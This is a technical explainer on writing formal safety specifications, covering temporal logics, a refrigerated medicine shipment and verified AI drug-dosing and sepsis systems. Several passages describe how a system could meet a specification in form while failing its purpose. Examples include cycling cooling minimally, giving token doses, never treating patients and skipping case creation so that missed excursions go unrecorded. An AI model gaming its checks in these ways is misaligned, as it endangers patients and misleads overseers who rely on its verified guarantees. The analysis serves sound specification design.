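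The writer also has to decide how often to reset the baseline for measuring added risk. If each hourly decision may add up to 0.5 percentage points of risk compared with doing nothing from then on, six decisions starting at noon could add 0.4 points each and all be allowed. Together, they can add 2.4 points. Applying the 0.5-point limit to the whole policy, measured from noon, would rule out that total.

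HASH's criterion that the system must never increase the risk of an excursion did not specify a baseline for comparison. A verifier could evaluate this version: "For each hospital, the probability that a dose arrives below 95% potency, when it would have arrived above that limit if the driver had carried on from noon, is at most 0.5%." This version refers to potency, which nobody on the road can measure, and to a journey that may never take place. The verifier can evaluate both inside the world model, but only if the model tracks the potency of each dose and the hidden faults that could spoil the dose.

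## Turning safety requirements into formulas

People state safety requirements in English, but a verifier works on formulas, so someone has to translate the requirements. The formulas are usually short. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of work on verifying systems that involve chance, including airbags, railways and pacemakers, and reports that safety specifications are typically fairly simple queries. In those fields, technical standards often set the acceptable failure rate in advance. HASH's four criteria for temperature management have no such preset rates, and most of the work of translating them is deciding what the English meant.

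### States, trajectories and time limits

A formula is built from predicates, which are conditions that are true or false in a given state. In the verification tool PRISM, the user writes a predicate as an expression over the model's variables, and the expression identifies all the states in which it is true, as PRISM's *Property Specification* explains. For the shipment, "in range" could stand for 2 ≤ T ≤ 8, where T is a pack's temperature.

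A trajectory is one possible course of events, written as a sequence of states. Temporal operators turn predicates into conditions on a trajectory. In the table, a and b are predicates and ¬ means "not".

| Notation | Meaning | For the shipment |
|---|---|---|
| G a | Always: a is true in every state | G in range: the pack never leaves 2 to 8°C |
| F a | Eventually: a is true in at least one state | F delivered: the pack arrives sooner or later |
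| a U b | Until: b becomes true at some point, and a is true in every state before that | in range U delivered: the pack arrives and stays in range on the way |
| a W b | Weak until: like U, but b may never become true, in which case a stays true forever | ¬delivered W cleared: nobody delivers the pack before a specialist clears it |
| G≤6h a, F≤24h b | The same operators with a time limit | F≤24h delivered: the pack arrives within 24 hours |

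A small difference in notation can change what a formula requires. If the clearance rule used U instead of W, it would also require a specialist to clear every pack eventually, so a policy that correctly destroyed a spoiled load would violate it.

### Probability bounds

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, adds an operator P that limits how likely a condition on trajectories must be. The formula

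P≥0.99 [ F≤24h delivered ]

is true in a state if, starting from there, the pack arrives within 24 hours with probability at least 0.99. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a requirement that, with at least 90% probability, no failure occurs within 10 steps. In the notation above, that is P≥0.9 [ G≤10 ¬failure ].

Some models assign no probabilities to certain possibilities, such as whether the door seal is leaking or the compressor is failing, because nobody can justify an estimate. PRISM then requires the bound to hold whichever possibility occurs, so a policy passes only if it meets the bound under the less favourable fault.

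The same rule can cause problems when the writer has not yet put the policy into the model. The system's own decisions then count as open choices, so the formula has to hold for every possible policy, including one that leaves the lorry parked in the sun.

### How far inside the limits

PCTL formulas apply to a whole range of possible trajectories, while signal temporal logic (STL) formulas apply to a single recorded or simulated trajectory of numbers, such as a temperature log. Evaluating an STL formula produces a yes or no and a margin, called robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates the formula.

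*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard rules for calculating margins. The margin of a simple comparison is the distance from the threshold, so a reading of 6.5°C has a margin of 1.5°C for "at most 8°C". "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, because both conditions must hold. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as a chain of "ands" over time, so its margin is the smallest at any moment. "Eventually" takes the largest margin at any moment.

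Suppose the logger records 4.0, 6.5, 7.8 and 8.3°C, and the formula is "always between 2 and 8°C":

| Reading (°C) | Distance above 2 | Distance below 8 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7.8 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8.3 | 6.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The smallest entry in the last column is −0.3, so the trip violates the rule by 0.3°C. The formula "eventually between 2 and 8°C" would have a margin of 2.0, because it only requires the temperature to be in that range at least once.

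The margin is useful when sensors are inaccurate. Chen and colleagues prove that the verdict stays the same as long as every value shifts by less than the size of the margin. With a margin of −0.3, we can conclude that the temperature left the range if the logger is always accurate to within 0.2°C, but not if it is accurate only to within 0.5°C. Because of this result, a formula can also allow for misplaced loggers by requiring a margin of at least 0.5 when packs may differ from the reading by half a degree.

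A monitor can also track the margin during the journey. After the reading of 7.8°C, the final margin can be at most 0.2. After 8.3°C, it can be at most −0.3, so the verdict is final before the journey ends.

### Why "delivered on time" needs a deadline

Computer scientists divide requirements on trajectories into two kinds. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness its formal definition and set it beside one for safety:

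- **Safety:** if a trajectory violates the property, there is some moment by which the damage is done. Every trajectory that begins with the same states up to that moment violates it too.
- **Liveness:** no beginning is beyond rescue. Every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"Always in range" is a safety property, because once a pack has reached 8.3°C, later cooling cannot undo the violation. "Eventually delivered" is a liveness property. A lorry that is three weeks late has not violated it, because the lorry may still arrive. An inspector could never enforce this rule, because they could not prove a violation from any log, however long.

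A requirement with a deadline can be shown to have failed once the deadline passes. The hospital runs out of stock at noon the next day, 24 hours after the start of the case. If the packs have not arrived by then, nothing that happens later can satisfy "delivered within 24 hours". In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observes that a promise of something good within a certain time has many characteristics of a safety property, and attributes this to time moving forward on its own.

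Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property of trajectories is a safety property combined with a liveness property. For example, "in range until delivered" combines "never out of range before delivery" with "eventually delivered". To prove the safety part, you find a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove the liveness part, you typically find a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever, such as the distance left to the hospital.

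A "safety specification" may contain both kinds, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" in a broader sense than this one. Reading the word narrowly and writing only prohibitions would be a mistake, because a system can satisfy any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. If the lorry never leaves a well-run depot, it never delivers a spoiled pack, never adds to the risk of an excursion and has no excursions to detect. Of HASH's four criteria, only the requirement to meet business and patient needs rules this out, and it is the vaguest.

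### Rewriting the ban on bad deliveries

The easiest of the four criteria to translate is the one that forbids delivering products which have failed, or which need an assessment after an excursion. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", it becomes

P≥0.999 [ G≤72h ¬(delivered ∧ (failed ∨ assessment pending)) ].

The formula requires that, with probability at least 0.999, at no point in the next 72 hours has a pack been delivered that has either failed or is still waiting for an assessment. It replaces "never" with a chance of up to one in a thousand because a bound of exactly 1 would fail as soon as the model allowed any excursion that the logger could miss.

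Even this formula depends on how its predicates are defined. If "delivered" stays true after the pack arrives, the formula still applies while the hospital stores the pack. If the hospital's refrigerator broke down on the second day, the pack would be both delivered and failed, and the AI system would be in breach for a failure it didn't cause. "Delivered" should be true only at the moment of handover, unless the writer also wants the specification to cover storage at the hospital.

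"Assessment pending" is ambiguous in a more dangerous way. If it means that somebody has opened a case in the company's quality system, an AI system that misses an excursion can open no case, deliver the pack and still satisfy the specification. According to ARIA's report, any excursion prompts an assessment, so the predicate should be true whenever a pack has been out of range since a specialist last cleared it, whether or not anyone noticed.

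The formula also needs a partner that requires delivery, such as

P≥0.99 [ F≤24h (delivered ∧ ¬failed) ].

A policy that meets both bounds may still violate the ban with probability up to 0.001 and miss the deadline with probability up to 0.01. It therefore obeys the ban and meets the deadline with probability at least 0.989. If the hospital needs 0.99 overall, at least one bound has to be tighter.

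### Rewriting "never increase excursion risk"

This criterion still needs a baseline. Suppose the probability of an excursion in the next 24 hours is 90% if the driver carries on, 5% if the lorry goes to the cold store and 2% if the system orders replacement packs.

One solution is to drop the comparison and set a ceiling, which PCTL can express directly:

P≤0.01 [ F≤24h excursion ].

None of the three options is within this limit, so the system has no permitted action just when someone most needs a decision. If the limit is 5% instead, the cold store and the replacement packs both pass.

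Keeping the comparison avoids that dead end because the baseline always passes. But if the baseline is "the driver carries on", a plan with an 89% chance of an excursion also passes. If the baseline is the best available option, the only plan that passes is to use the replacement packs, regardless of the effect on the hospital they were meant for.

PCTL cannot express the comparison in a single formula. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018) point out in *HyperPCTL* that PCTL refers to only one trajectory at a time and cannot relate the probabilities of separate runs. In many cases, an engineer can instead use PRISM's P=? query, which returns a probability rather than true or false, to calculate the risk under the policy and under the baseline, then subtract one from the other.

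### Rewriting "always correctly detect and respond"

This criterion combines a claim about sensors with a claim about the policy. With ⇒ for "if … then", they can be separated like this:

- **Detection:** P≥0.98 [ G≤24h (excursion ⇒ F≤10min alarm) ]
- **Response:** P≥1 [ G≤24h (alarm ⇒ F≤10min order to divert) ]

Both formulas nest one temporal operator inside another under a single probability bound. Plain PCTL does not allow this, but richer logics in the same family do.

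The response can hold with certainty in the model because the alarm and the order are both events inside the software. Detection depends on the logger, so it can't be certain, and the model has to represent the true temperature separately from the reading. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list such models, called partially observable, among the field's more recent extensions. If both formulas hold, then with probability at least 0.98 every excursion leads to an order within 20 minutes. The formulas don't cover whether the driver obeys the order, which is a separate assumption.

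A system that detects nothing can satisfy the detection formula, because a trip with no excursion automatically satisfies "if there is an excursion, an alarm follows". If excursions occur on 1% of trips, a system with no detector satisfies the condition on the other 99% and so meets the 0.98 bound. Requiring the detection of 98% of excursions would mean raising the bound to 0.9998, since a miss may then occur on only 2% of 1% of trips. The right bound therefore depends on how common excursions are, and it has to be recalculated when that changes.

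It is safer to specify a conditional probability, requiring a timely alarm in at least 98% of trips that have an excursion, than to nest one PCTL probability bound inside another. The nested formula would require a 98% chance of an alarm from every state in which an excursion begins. But a state includes hidden facts, and in one of those states the logger may have failed. The chance of an alarm from that state is zero, so the whole formula fails, however rare logger failures are.

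The word "correctly" presumably also rules out false alarms, because a system that sounded the alarm all day would detect every excursion. False alarms are hard to define for a system that acts on forecasts. If the driver responds to an alarm and gets the lorry to the cold store in time, the trajectory contains an alarm and no excursion, just as it would if the alarm had been unnecessary. To distinguish the two cases, the specification has to refer to what would have happened if the driver had carried on.

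### Rewriting "overall business and patient needs are met"

The last criterion does not yet describe a set of states, because even a complete description of the world at noon tomorrow would not let anyone determine from the wording alone whether "overall needs" were met. Parts of it can be translated into formulas. "Every hospital keeps at least one day's stock for the next week" is a condition on states with a time limit, and so is a limit on the cost of a diversion.

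HASH's own example, that the system should not take stock from a higher-priority destination for a lower one, also becomes a formula once each destination has a priority number:

G ¬(stock moves from i to j ∧ priority of i > priority of j), for every pair of destinations i and j.

ARIA's report lists factors that might go into such numbers, including how medically critical the product is and whether there is another supply, as well as the value of the shipment and contractual penalties. It describes demand urgency and the risk of running out as changing over time, so the formula has to use the priority at the moment of the decision. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give contractual penalties relative to a patient's need.

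Even with agreed numbers, the example covers only a small part of the criterion. It allows the system to take all of a lower-priority hospital's stock and give it to a higher-priority hospital that already has enough for three weeks.

### A formula that passes the wrong shipments

A formula can be precise, easy to check and wrong. Many products tolerate a short time outside their range, so a writer might permit any excursion that lasts less than 30 minutes:

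G (out of range ⇒ F≤30min in range).

This form is common. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) uses it for the rule that a shared resource is never occupied for more than 100 time units without interruption. It is a problem for a medicine because it limits only uninterrupted time out of range. Suppose the compressor is failing and brings the load back into range for one minute in every half hour. Over the six-hour journey, the packs spend 12 × 29 = 348 of 360 minutes out of range, and the journey still satisfies the formula. A system that optimises for the least cooling that satisfies the formula could arrive at the same pattern, because one minute in every thirty is enough.

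The STL margin for "always in range" does not show the problem either, because it depends only on the worst moment. One minute at 8.3°C and a whole afternoon at 8.3°C both score −0.3.

Chen and colleagues found the same gap in a simulated artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. Their specification limits high blood glucose to a quarter of the day, or 360 minutes. In one simulated day, glucose was high for spells of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. Each spell is well under the limit, but together they last 380 minutes. Ordinary STL has no operator that adds up time, so Chen and colleagues added one. It requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window. With this operator, the writer could limit exposure on the six-hour journey to 60 minutes by requiring the packs to be in range for a total of at least 300 minutes.

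The new operator has its own margin. If the rule for the four readings above were "in range at least three times out of four", the margin would be the third largest of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.3, which is 0.2, so the trip would pass.

The other solution leaves the logic alone and changes the state. Add a counter e to the world model that goes up by one for every minute out of range and never goes down. The limit is then an ordinary "always" formula:

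P≥0.99 [ G≤6h e ≤ 60 ].

A counter of minutes still treats 8.3°C and 25°C alike. According to ARIA's report, the assessment after an excursion compares both its extent and its duration with the product's known durability. A better counter therefore adds more for a hot minute than for a warm one, so that it estimates lost potency. Its value must also stay with the batch when the packs change lorries. If it resets to zero at each change, four journeys with 59 minutes of exposure each will pass a 60-minute limit, although the packs have been out of range for nearly four hours.

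Adding a counter that runs from 0 to 60, with one more value for "over the limit", can multiply the number of states in the model by 62. A separate counter for each of 400 packs would make the model far too large to use, so the modeller would have to group packs that warm up together.

PRISM can also calculate the expected total of a quantity over a trajectory. A limit on expected exposure may be simpler than the counter, but it restricts only the average across trips. If nine trips in ten have no exposure and the tenth has 300 minutes, the average is 30 minutes, but the load on the tenth trip may still be ruined.

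### Requirements that compare trajectories

Some requirements, such as equal care for city and rural patients, can't be written as a formula about one trajectory, however much the writer adds to the state. Suppose a patient misses a dose with probability 1% at city hospitals and 4% at rural ones. A single trajectory shows only whether a patient got the dose, not that rural patients fare worse. A 5% limit for every patient wouldn't detect the difference either, since both groups meet it. Such a probability bound only measures how often trajectories meet a condition that can be checked on each one separately.

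To forbid disproportionate harm, the specification has to compare two probabilities. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) uses the example of loans to two demographic groups to give two standard ways of doing so, the difference between the groups' probabilities and their ratio. For missed doses, the difference is three percentage points and the ratio is four. Reducing both probabilities may improve only one of these measures. If they fell to 0.1% and 0.4%, the difference would shrink to 0.3 points but the ratio would still be four. A system could satisfy a limit on either measure by letting city patients miss doses as often as rural ones, so the specification must also keep the limit for every patient.

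Hyperproperties are requirements that relate several runs of a system. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives symmetry and robustness as examples. A robustness rule for the shipment might be that a difference of 0.1°C in one reading should not change whether a hospital gets its medicine. The requirement "no more excursion risk than the baseline" is also a hyperproperty.

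Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's logic, HyperPCTL, can express such comparisons for models in which every uncertainty has a probability, and a verifier can reduce its formulas to ordinary PCTL. The 2020 paper extends the idea to models with open choices, where it finds that this simple reduction no longer works. The shipment shows how subtracting two worst cases can go wrong. Suppose the risk of an excursion is as follows:

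| | Under the policy | Under the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Door seal is leaking | 1% | 2% |
| Compressor is failing | 4% | 6% |

When the policy and the baseline are compared under the same fault, the policy lowers the risk from 2% to 1% if the seal is leaking and from 6% to 4% if the compressor is failing. An engineer who wants to be cautious might instead subtract the baseline's lowest risk, 2%, from the policy's highest, 4%. The policy would then appear to add two percentage points of risk, but only because the calculation assumes a failing compressor for the policy and a leaking seal for the baseline.

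## Drug dosing: what has been specified and proved

Unlike the shipment formulas, a safety formula for choosing a patient's next antibiotic dose already has an AI system that meets it. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to choose doses of vancomycin. They proved that, in their model of the body, the drug level never exceeds a toxic limit, however many doses the network gives.

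Vancomycin treats severe bacterial infections, but its range of safe and effective doses is narrow. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little lets the infection continue. Sirman and colleagues cite a clinical study in which 31.7% of patients suffered kidney damage from the drug.

### From a toxic limit to a condition on one dose

Their world model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, which pharmacologists call a one-compartment model. The patient swallows a dose D, which passes into the blood at a rate set by an absorption constant kₐ. The body clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, with an elimination constant kₑ. If V is the volume through which the drug spreads, the concentration t hours after the dose is

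C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The concentration from one dose rises to a single peak after ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) hours and then falls. When the patient takes several doses, the total concentration is the sum of the concentrations from each dose.

Every 12 hours the network receives the patient's blood drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The specification covers patients aged 18 to 89 weighing 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40°C and 7,500 to 20,000 white cells per microlitre. Their starting drug concentration can be anything from zero to the toxic limit, L.

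The total concentration must never exceed L. This requirement is an "always" formula with no time limit, which existing tools cannot check directly. Tools that analyze a neural network on its own handle only linear conditions on one decision at a time. Tools that analyze the network and the body together accumulate approximation errors at every step, so they can cover only a limited period.

Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on a single dose that would guarantee the limit for all time. Write f(c) for the dose the network chooses when the concentration is c. The condition is that, for every c from 0 to L,

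c + (peak concentration produced by f(c)) ≤ L.

This is enough if the time between doses is at least the time a dose takes to peak. The drug level from earlier doses is then already falling when the network makes its next decision, so those doses can never again contribute more than c.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that kₐ is 0.2 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 litres and L is 20 mg per litre. The concentration from a dose peaks after ln 2 / 0.1, or about 6.9 hours, which is less than 12 hours. The two exponentials are then 1/2 and 1/4, so the peak is D/50 × 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = D/100. A dose of 1,000 mg therefore adds at most 10 mg per litre. If the patient already has 8 mg per litre, the dose may add up to 12 more, so the network may give up to 1,200 mg.

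The condition is conservative because the old 8 mg per litre has halved by the time the new dose peaks, so the actual total reaches only about 16.3 mg per litre. When the next dose is due, about 12.5 mg per litre remains, and the network may give at most 750 mg.

### How the proof works

The peak is always a fixed multiple of the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output. This makes it simple enough for Marabou, a program that searches for inputs that make a neural network violate a given condition. The network is small, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and Marabou confirms that no combination of inputs in the permitted ranges produces too large a dose.

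Sirman and colleagues wrote the condition in Vehicle, a language for specifying neural networks. Vehicle translates the same text into queries for Marabou and into an assumption for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs. A copying error therefore cannot make the condition that Marabou checks differ from the one that the proof relies on.

The proof in Rocq is by induction on the number of doses. A single dose cannot exceed L, because under the condition it stays within L even with c added. If the total has stayed within L for some number of doses, then it is some c′ ≤ L when the next dose is due, and the contribution of the earlier doses only falls from then on. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and under the condition c′ plus this peak is at most L. The total therefore stays within L for one more dose, and so for any number of doses.

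The specification needed one change because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities. To find a counterexample to "at most L", it would have to search for totals strictly greater than L. Sirman and colleagues therefore split the condition in two. When the patient's drug level is up to 99% of L, the predicted total must be strictly below L. When the level is between 99% and 100% of L, the network must return a dose smaller than a tiny amount ε, which counts as zero. In the example, a patient above 19.8 mg per litre gets nothing.

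They also list weaknesses in this chain. Vehicle does not supply a certificate for Marabou's result, so Rocq accepts it as an axiom, and a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. Finding a condition and proving that it suffices takes a lot of work, and for some systems no linear condition suffices.

### Drug already in the blood

The theorem covers patients who start with any concentration up to L, but the total it bounds includes only the doses the network gives. The starting concentration affects the choice of the first dose but does not appear in the equations after that. The proof also defines the network's later decisions using this incomplete total.

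If the patient in the example starts at 20 mg per litre, the condition forces the first dose to be zero. Twelve hours later, 6.0 mg per litre of the original drug remains, but the theorem's total is zero, so the condition allows a dose of 2,000 mg. That dose alone peaks at exactly 20 mg per litre, and the theorem holds, even though the concentration in the patient's blood reaches about 23.1 mg per litre.

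Sirman and colleagues say their sum is an overestimate because the body clears the drug faster when there is more of it. But clearance in this model is proportional to concentration, so the sum is exact, with no margin to cover the drug it leaves out. As written, the theorem bounds the real concentration throughout treatment only for patients who start with none of the drug in their body.

The condition on the network is strong enough to keep the patient below the limit. For example, if the network receives a blood measurement of 6.0 instead of the computed zero, it may give at most 1,400 mg, which is safe. The theorem could easily be corrected to cover this case by adding the term c × e^(−kₑt) to the total, and the same induction would prove it. The proof would still assume that the starting drug level is already falling, which is false for someone who swallowed a dose an hour earlier.

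### The assumptions about the patient

The guarantee depends on the values of kₐ, kₑ and V that someone supplies before the check. The simulator that produced the training data adjusts V for each patient's age and weight, but the verified condition uses a fixed V because letting it vary would make the condition non-linear. If the patient's true volume is 35 litres instead of the assumed 50, the 1,200 mg dose takes the concentration to about 21.4 mg per litre. If the volume is right but the kidneys clear the drug at half the assumed rate, the concentration reaches about 20.4 mg per litre. Kidney function can change during treatment, and vancomycin itself can cause the change. The check also covers temperatures only up to 40°C, so the guarantee does not apply to a patient whose fever rises to 40.5°C.

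A larger problem is that the model assumes the patient swallows the drug. For severe infections, hospitals give vancomycin into a vein, because very little of it passes from the gut into the blood. Patients take it by mouth mainly for bowel infections. An infusion raises the concentration much faster than the slow absorption in the model does. If the patient with 8 mg per litre received the permitted 1,200 mg as a two-hour infusion, the concentration would reach about 28 mg per litre.

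The method should still work with this correction. After an infusion ends, the concentration in a one-compartment model still falls from a single peak, which is still a fixed multiple of the dose. But the correction would require replacing the equation, redoing part of the proof and checking the network again. Sirman and colleagues say that more accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments, and they chose the simple one to keep the proof manageable.

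### A controller that hardly treats

The specification has an upper limit but no lower one. A network could give 1 mg every 12 hours, whatever the patient's condition, and each dose would raise the drug concentration by at most 0.01 mg per litre. If 1 mg is below ε, this network passes every check in the specification, including one that requires each dose to be greater than zero, but leaves the infection untreated.

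The actual network probably does better, because it learned from a dosing rule that responds to illness, applied to 50 simulated patients over 24 days. But nobody has shown that it does, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate its performance, since they only wanted to show that a network could meet the specification. Their simulator has equations for how temperature and white cell count respond to the drug, but the specification covers neither.

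A lower limit on the drug concentration would exclude the 1 mg network. In the example, if the patient starts with no drug, 800 mg every 12 hours always meets the single-dose condition, and from the third day it leaves at least 10 mg per litre just before each dose. A specification could therefore require 10 mg per litre from the third day on, but not 15. At concentrations of 15 mg per litre or more, the single-dose condition limits each dose to at most 500 mg, and 500 mg every 12 hours leaves less than 7 mg per litre. Anyone who adds a lower limit therefore has to check that some policy can meet both that limit and the single-dose condition.

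### Insulin: limits on both sides

Insulin lowers blood glucose, and people with type 1 diabetes make too little of it. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) includes a case study that tests the rule that a simulated adolescent's glucose must not exceed an upper limit during a day with two to five meals. That rule sets no lower limit, so it would permit a large insulin overdose, which could kill the patient.

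Other specifications from the same period set both an upper and a lower limit on glucose. The simplest, in *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019), requires glucose to always stay between 70 and 180 mg per decilitre. A controller that gives no insulin breaks the upper limit, and one that gives too much breaks the lower limit.

The lower and upper glucose limits need not be equally strict. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) sets the safe range at 4 to 16 mmol per litre, or roughly 72 to 288 mg per decilitre. The lower limit is the level at which low glucose begins. The upper limit is above 11 mmol per litre, the clinical threshold for high glucose, because a short rise after a meal is tolerable and low glucose is more dangerous.

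Besides the limit on total time at high glucose described earlier, Chen and colleagues limit the time at low glucose and require a minimum time in range. They point out that low episodes can each be brief and still happen too often.

Work from 2026 has focused on checking such rules in realistic simulations and enforcing them while the system runs. *SENTIL* (2026) tests an insulin pump on 1,000 simulated days with three meals each, varying glucose sensor noise and patient features such as insulin sensitivity and body weight. The check takes 4.3 minutes. If all 1,000 days passed, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the simulator is below about 0.3%. This guarantee is much weaker than the proof for vancomycin, which covers an unlimited number of doses. But the simulator is far closer to a real patient, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts it as a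 substitute for animal studies before human trials.

Earlier doses of insulin may still be working when the next one is given, which clinicians call stacking. A fixed rule based on the current glucose reading often fails to prevent the resulting low glucose. The system in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a shield, a separate program that checks doses before the patient receives them. A learned model predicts how glucose will change after each dose the policy rates highly, and the shield penalises the dose if glucose is predicted to go too low or too high. The shield's thresholds are stricter than the clinical limits of 70 and 180 mg/dL, to allow for prediction errors.

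A two-sided rule can also fail because of how engineers prepare the data. Hourly glucose readings of 55, 95, 125 and 125 include a dangerous low but average 100. If a system stores only four-hour averages, the stored value satisfies the rule "always between 70 and 180" and the low goes undetected.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that this happens often in real intensive-care records. Averaging hid many episodes of low and high glucose. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell into the same time block, the processed data put them in the wrong order more than 70% of the time, so the reading looked like a result of the change.

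They then trained dosing policies with three different algorithms on data from 30 virtual patients. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than the policy that generated the data. The usual way of estimating a policy's performance from past records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Of 50 studies that trained treatment policies on past medical data, 43 resampled the data into regular intervals, and only three tested their policy in a prospective human trial.

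### Sepsis: rules about dangerous decisions

The best-known of these treatment systems, the AI Clinician, also works in four-hour blocks. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it learned from data on 17,083 intensive-care patients and sorts each patient's condition into one of 750 states. Its designers rewarded it when patients survived and did not list any decisions as unsafe.

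The first safety rule York researchers studied for this kind of system concerned sudden changes in dose. Vasopressors act within minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) tested a related system trained on the same hospital database. It chose among five vasopressor levels, typically 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They counted how many of 2,160 patients would have their dose switched between the lowest and highest levels in a single step.

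They then gave the system information about the change from the previous dose, added a penalty for changes above 0.75, and trained it again:

| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump between lowest and highest | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value of the policy | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

Retraining removed more than three quarters of the jumps, but it also cut the policy's estimated advantage over clinicians from 3.74 to 0.91. Both values come from past records, so neither policy has shown any advantage in patients.

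Under this rule, the system could still give a trace dose in one step and the maximum in the next without a penalty. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786, for example, is a change of 0.746, just under the threshold. The retrained policy's changes were smaller overall, so it does not seem to have relied on this gap, but the count in the table would not have included such jumps.

A team of safety engineers, machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant identified six hazards of vasopressor treatment for *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021). These include "No vasopressor administered", sudden changes, delays and wrong doses. The paper develops the safety argument only for sudden changes. A policy that never gives vasopressors makes no sudden changes, so it would score better than the clinicians on that hazard.

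Their requirement for that hazard was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice". The retrained policy made sudden changes in 8% of patients, compared with 3% for clinicians, and they judged that this met the requirement. A hospital might well disagree, and the requirement sets no numerical limit to decide the question.

The York group later worked with colleagues at Imperial College London, where the AI Clinician originated, to write rules against both kinds of error. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four unsafe decisions and counted how often they occurred across 984,269 decision points in the AI Clinician's training data. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury, and central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

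| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 54% of 29,089 points |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 points |
| Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 54% of 661 points |
| Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 37% of 9,409 points |

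A policy that never treats anyone would never break the two rules against overtreatment. But it would break the first rule at all 29,089 points, more than the clinicians' total of 21,489 unsafe decisions under all four rules. Token treatment is harder to catch, since giving 21 mL of fluid an hour to a patient whose blood pressure has fallen to 40 breaks none of the four.

The original AI Clinician made 20,079 of these decisions, 6% fewer than the clinicians. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each one, which reduced the number to 18,929, or 12% fewer than the clinicians. Many remained because a penalty discourages a decision without blocking it. A filter that checked the measurements and blocked the listed decisions would reduce the count to zero.

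It is less clear that zero would be right. Some doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high after a bleed around the brain, and some leave low pressure untreated in patients who are dying. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but expect some remained. The rules use only pressures and doses, so a deliberate exception counts the same as a mistake. A hard constraint would need a variable for the goal of treatment, or a way for a doctor to override it.

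Dying patients can also distort what a system learns. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, compared two sepsis models, one of which matched clinicians' doses much more closely. Blood lactate is a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and guidelines use it to guide resuscitation. Ren and Liao varied the lactate values in the patients' data from low to high and left everything else unchanged. As lactate rose, the model that matched clinicians' doses more closely cut treatment by about 15%, then partly reversed the cut, while the other increased treatment by about 10%.

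Ren and Liao's explanation is that the better imitator learned from doctors who withdrew treatment from dying patients with high lactate. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the records do not label such withdrawals. Their test compares the same patient at different lactate levels, which a limit on single decisions cannot do. But it ranks the treatment levels and ignores their size, so a policy that gave every patient a negligible dose, rising very slightly with lactate, would get a perfect score.

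Researchers have not agreed on a limit for lactate either. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a safety cost to lactate above 2.0 mmol per litre, the usual sign of poor blood supply to the tissues. The cost rises by half a point per mmol, up to two points. The benchmark adds costs for low urine output, low blood oxygen and excessive blood pressure, and requires the average total to be at most 0.8. A patient whose lactate stayed at 3.6 would reach that limit from lactate alone. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets its lactate limit at 8.5 to avoid restricting the policy too much. A patient whose lactate stays at 8 therefore incurs the maximum lactate cost under the 2.0 rule without violating the 8.5 rule.

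## Encoding regulatory requirements

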